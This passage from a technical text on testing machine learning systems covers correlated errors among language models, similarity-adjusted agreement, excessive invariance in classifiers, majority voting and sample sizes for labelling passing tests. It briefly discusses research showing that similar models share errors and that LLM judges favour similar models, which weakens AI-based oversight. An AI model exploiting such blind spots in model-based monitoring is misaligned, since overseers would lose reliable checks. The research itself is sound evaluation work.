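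Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong according to the key. Every model chose the same option on one of them, and flawed questions explained some of this agreement. But in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, removing the suspicious questions changed the average error by only about 5 per cent.

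Shared errors are a bigger problem for majority voting than for a differential test with many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so a test that reported every disagreement could have missed a shared wrong answer on at most 1.6 per cent. Someone would still have had to work out which model was right on each reported question.

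### Accuracy and similarity

Two accurate models agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. For two models that are 70 per cent accurate on questions with four options, it is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 0.52. If the models actually agree on 76 per cent of questions, κ = 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of just their top answers.)

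Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. The leaderboard data used by Kim, Garg and colleagues showed the same trend.

Language models that act as judges also tend to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. After controlling for accuracy, they found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 between similarity and the judges' scores. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. These correlations don't establish that similarity caused the higher scores, because the researchers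 had no way to make a model less similar without also changing its ability.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, disagreement between two such judges would expose only about 0.92 × 0.44 = 40 per cent of either one's errors. Five smaller open models were 66 per cent accurate and had an error correlation of 0.20.

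Wrong labels could account for part of the difference. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5 per cent of questions, their errors are independent, and 3 per cent of the labels are wrong. Both models will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled questions, so their measured accuracy would be 92 per cent and their error correlation 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation for their open models, but those models made many real errors, so a few bad labels would affect the correlation less. On a second dataset, the three leading models were only 71 per cent accurate and their error correlation was 0.60, so high accuracy alone does not explain the similarity.

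Forecasting errors can look even more similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because models that give similar forecasts will all be far off when something unlikely happens. For example, if two forecasters answered 60 per cent to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

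### Networks that ignore changes that matter

When a network violates an invariance relation, a developer may train it to resist the changes that caused the violation. This can make the network also ignore changes that alter the right answer, a fault known as excessive invariance.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated the fault with a network that can run backwards. From each photograph, the network calculates scores that determine the class, along with many other numbers that don't affect it. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse to produce a new picture. The new picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The researchers also used gradient-based search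 to produce similar pictures for an ordinary network.

Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training a network to resist small changes makes this fault worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured it in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct label on 87 per cent of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An invariance test within that limit could not find a violation on those images.

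A change of 0.4 is enough to draw a visible grey stroke on a black background. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within this limit to make them look like different digits, then asked people to label the results. The classifier's labels matched people's labels on 60 per cent of the examples made by an automated method and only 12 per cent of those made by hand.

The limit can be too large for some changes and too small for others. Suppose changing some pixels of a 3 by 0.3 turns it into a 5. A network that keeps the label "3" for every change up to 0.4 will mislabel that 5. If the limit is below 0.3, the network may still fail on larger changes that leave the digit a 3, such as a lighter background.

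A better measure of distance would count every change that preserves the label as smaller than any change that alters it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one. A tester who could write a perfect invariance relation for digits would therefore already have an oracle. Their experiments used only handwritten digits, which were then the only image task for which researchers could train networks to resist such large changes.

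### Other relations and more varied models

Relations that require the output to change can expose both a constant classifier and excessive invariance. For example, requiring a new label for the handmade digits would have caught the guaranteed classifier most of the time. But someone has to confirm that the correct label did change. Only 37 of the 100 digits the automated method altered clearly became different digits, so a tester who required a new label for all 100 would get many false positives.

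A classifier that swaps "3" and "5" passes this kind of test too. When a 3 becomes a 5, its output changes from "5" to "3", as the relation requires. A test that checks only whether a score moves in the right direction can also miss that the score is too high or too low overall. The rain forecaster could raise its forecast from 90 to 95 per cent when clouds appear, even if both forecasts are far too high.

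Combining relations helps only if they catch different errors. Two relations that each miss 70 per cent of wrong answers together miss 49 per cent if their misses are independent, but 63 per cent if the second misses 90 per cent of the errors that the first missed. The faulty sine program that returned −sin(x) satisfied three relations. In the forecasting experiments by Paleka and colleagues, all ten relations combined predicted accuracy less well than the best one alone.

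Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence for using varied models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved 43 to 44 per cent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, but less than 30 per cent when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

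Voting also helped in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, where the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program that failed 10,469 times inflated the single-program average, which would have been about 173 without it.

Comparing a strong model with a weaker one exposes more of the strong model's errors but has a drawback. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones. The table applies their averages to 1,000 questions, of which the leading model gets 80 wrong.

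| Second model | Disagreements to check | Leading model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (92% accurate, ρ = 0.56) | 65 | 32 |
| A smaller open model (66% accurate, ρ = 0.07) | 348 | 44 |

With the smaller model, the tester has to check 283 more disagreements to find 12 more errors.

### Labelling a sample of the passes

None of these remedies reveals how many errors remain. To estimate that, a tester can take a random sample of the tests that passed and find the right answer for each. If a share q of all passes are wrong, the probability that a sample of n contains no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. A clean sample rules out a rate of q or more, with 95 per cent confidence, once this probability falls to 0.05:

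n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

The tester should choose n in advance. The last column gives the sample size needed if the sample turns out to contain one error.

| Rate of hidden errors to rule out | Labelled passes needed, no errors found | Labelled passes needed, one error found |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

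A much smaller sample can reveal a serious problem. The two classifiers with an error correlation of 0.6 were wrong on 6.9 per cent of the answers they agreed on, so a sample of 42 labelled agreements would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error.

The calculation assumes that the labels are right and that the sample resembles the inputs the system will meet in use. A sample of DeepXplore's altered images, for instance, would be a poor guide to performance on ordinary photographs. If the labellers make mistakes on 1 per cent of inputs, they cannot establish a rate of 0.1 per cent, however many inputs they label.

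Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small labelled set to measure how strongly judges' errors are correlated and to choose how to combine their votes. But a judge that is 92 per cent accurate makes only about eight errors in 100 examples, too few to estimate the correlation precisely. When they used 100 labelled examples to choose a voting method for each of eight other datasets, their program chose an ordinary majority vote every time.

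This approach cannot establish very low failure rates. Six of the students' programs completed a million tests without a failure, but that shows only that each fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Using several versions does not avoid the problem, because experiments cannot confirm that the versions fail independently at such low rates.
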